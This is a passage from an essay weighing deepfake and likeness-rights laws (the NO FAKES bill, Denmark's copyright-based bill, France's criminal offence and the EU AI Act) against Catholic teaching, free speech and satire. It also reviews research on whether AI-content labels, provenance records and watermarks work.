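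Suppose a nineteen-year-old singer sells all rights in her voice for a sum that seems enormous to her. Ten years later she loses the ability to speak and wants to use a clone of her voice. If those rights were property like any other, she would need the buyer's permission, and the buyer could use her voice to advertise a political party she detests. That outcome is plainly wrong, even though she agreed to the sale.

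People may still earn money from their faces, even if faces are sacred. Actors, newsreaders and models have always relied partly on their faces for a living, and the Church has not condemned them for it. The Church's teaching on work suggests where to draw the line. It allows a person to sell her labour for a wage but not to sell herself into slavery, even willingly. By analogy, an actress may let a studio use a replica of her in one film whose script she has read, but she may not permanently sign over the rights to her face.

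The NO FAKES bill comes close to this. A living person could not transfer ownership of the right. She could license it for up to ten years, but only in a signed contract that describes the intended uses reasonably specifically. A minor's licence could last no more than five years, and a court would have to approve the contract. These limits would stop the singer from selling her voice permanently, though ten years is a long time for a nineteen-year-old, and an exclusive licence could still keep her from using her own clone during that period. After her death, her heirs could sell the right like any other asset, which is harder to reconcile with Leo's view that the dead still belong to God.

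Copyright scholars have a different objection to the Danish plan. In an August 2025 blog post, Bernt Hugenholtz called it the "wrong legal framework". A written question to the minister in the Danish parliament raised his criticism (Folketinget, 2025). Copyright traditionally exists to help creative work circulate through licences and payment, but the government wanted to stop imitations from circulating.

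The government's choice has a practical defence. Platforms already have staff and software for removing material that infringes copyright, while a victim who brings a claim based on her dignity may wait years for a court to decide. Most people will also use the right only to refuse permission. On this view, the name of the right matters less than whether anybody can sell it permanently, and a Danish law that forbade such sales would answer most of the moral objection.

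A country can also protect faces without creating property in them. France, for example, amended its criminal code to make it an offence to publish AI-generated images or speech of a person without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or expressly labelled as such (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). The offence creates no right that anyone could sell, but unlike the Danish bill, it permits labelled fakes, however degrading, unless another law forbids them.

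### Free speech and satire

Any law that lets people suppress pictures of themselves will attract those with something to hide. Politicians would like to suppress many accurate pictures of themselves and most satirical ones, and the exemptions for satire exist to stop them. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Danish exemption also covers political and social criticism, but not misinformation that poses serious dangers to others.

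Stampe has been a target herself: someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told reporters that seeing her body and face manipulated crossed a line, even if the clip ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satirical page. She added that a fellow politician, Karsten Hønge, had been misused in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. Her reaction is understandable, but it is also what satirists fear, because a minister who dislikes being mocked is proposing a law that affects satire. She accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it, citing Denmark's strong tradition of satire.

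But a platform has to decide before any court does, with little time and thousands of other complaints waiting. It may be liable if it leaves up an illegal fake, but it loses almost nothing if it takes down a lawful joke. The American Act adds to this imbalance because it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and has no specific penalty for false requests. The NO FAKES bill does make people liable for knowingly false notices, and in Europe the Digital Services Act entitles users to a reason for a removal and a way to contest it. These safeguards help, but a joke about a recent debate has little value if the platform restores it months later.

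A mandatory label can also ruin a parody. In October 2024, an American federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The man who challenged it had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The law would have required a notice in type so large that it filled his whole screen. Article 50 avoids this problem by letting the makers of evidently satirical or artistic work disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the work.

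Supporters of the narrower bans have a stronger reply, because a satirist can show that a minister is corrupt without making a realistic video of her naked. In the amended AI Act, the European Union admits that the ban on intimate deepfakes interferes with freedom of expression but calls it justified and "closely tailored". The ban applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it exempts cartoonish or physically impossible bodies and anything the person has agreed to.

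Leo's request to lawmakers is far broader than any of these laws. "False, manipulative or misleading content" could include much advertising and most election campaigns, and a government could easily abuse a power to curb it. American courts would probably strike down a law worded that way, because the First Amendment protects many false statements. Leo's warning in the encyclical against centralised control of information suggests that he does not want such a law, but he never says how regulators should curb misleading content without one.

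The Church's recent history gives Leo a reason for caution. Suppose a victim of abuse secretly records a bishop admitting that he moved a guilty priest to another parish. If the bishop can have the recording removed quickly by calling it an imitation, a law meant to protect faces and voices helps him hide what he did. Such a rule would have made work harder for the journalists whom Leo thanked in the encyclical. The law should therefore require stronger proof that a recording is fake when it concerns someone's use of public office than when it shows a private person undressed.

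### Do labels last, and do viewers believe them?

The simplest label is a visible notice, but anyone can crop it out. A provenance record is harder to fake. Content Credentials, a standard that several large technology companies support, attaches signed data to a file to show which camera or program produced it and what happened to it afterwards. But a screenshot doesn't carry over the data, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload.

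An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. In a picture, the generator slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see, so the mark often survives a screenshot. But watermarks can also be removed. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al.) shows that adding noise to a picture and letting an image generator clean it up destroys many such marks while leaving the picture looking much the same. Since each method fails in different circumstances, the EU's code of practice generally requires several layers of marking, as Faegre Drinker reports.

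A mark helps viewers only if they see it. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few people look. Article 50 had not yet come into effect, but it might not have changed the result. Its duties fall on those who make or use generators, so it does not require a platform that only hosts a clip to display the mark. Leo asks platforms for farsightedness, but asking them to show the marks they receive would have been more useful.

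Viewers who see a label usually believe it, but it may not have the effect lawmakers expect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing and warned some of them that it was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence but did not eliminate it. Some people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged whether the person was guilty.

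Disclosing that a video is fake may not protect the person shown. A viewer who knows that a video of his colleague is fake has still seen it, and he may remember it the next time they meet.

Labels don't stop persuasion either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Nearly everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, yet the arguments changed their opinions as much as they changed the opinions of people who saw no label. That is not necessarily a failure, since machine authorship doesn't make a good argument worse. But lawmakers who want to curb manipulation cannot rely on telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

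Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that readers rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Readers seem to have assumed that no human had been involved. A newspaper that follows Leo's advice and marks an article it translated with AI may therefore lose trust it deserves.

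Earlier research on fact-checking found that when some false headlines carry warnings, readers become more likely to believe the false ones that don't. AI labels could easily have the same effect. Honest companies will label their output, but fraudsters will remove the labels or use generators that never add them, and viewers used to seeing labels may take an unlabeled fake for a real recording.

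For this reason some engineers prefer to mark genuine recordings, which doesn't require catching every fake. A camera that digitally signs each picture when it is taken gives the photographer evidence that is hard to forge. A newspaper can easily use such cameras, but a woman who films a policeman beating her brother may not own one. The signed record may also include the time, place and device, which she would not want the police to know.
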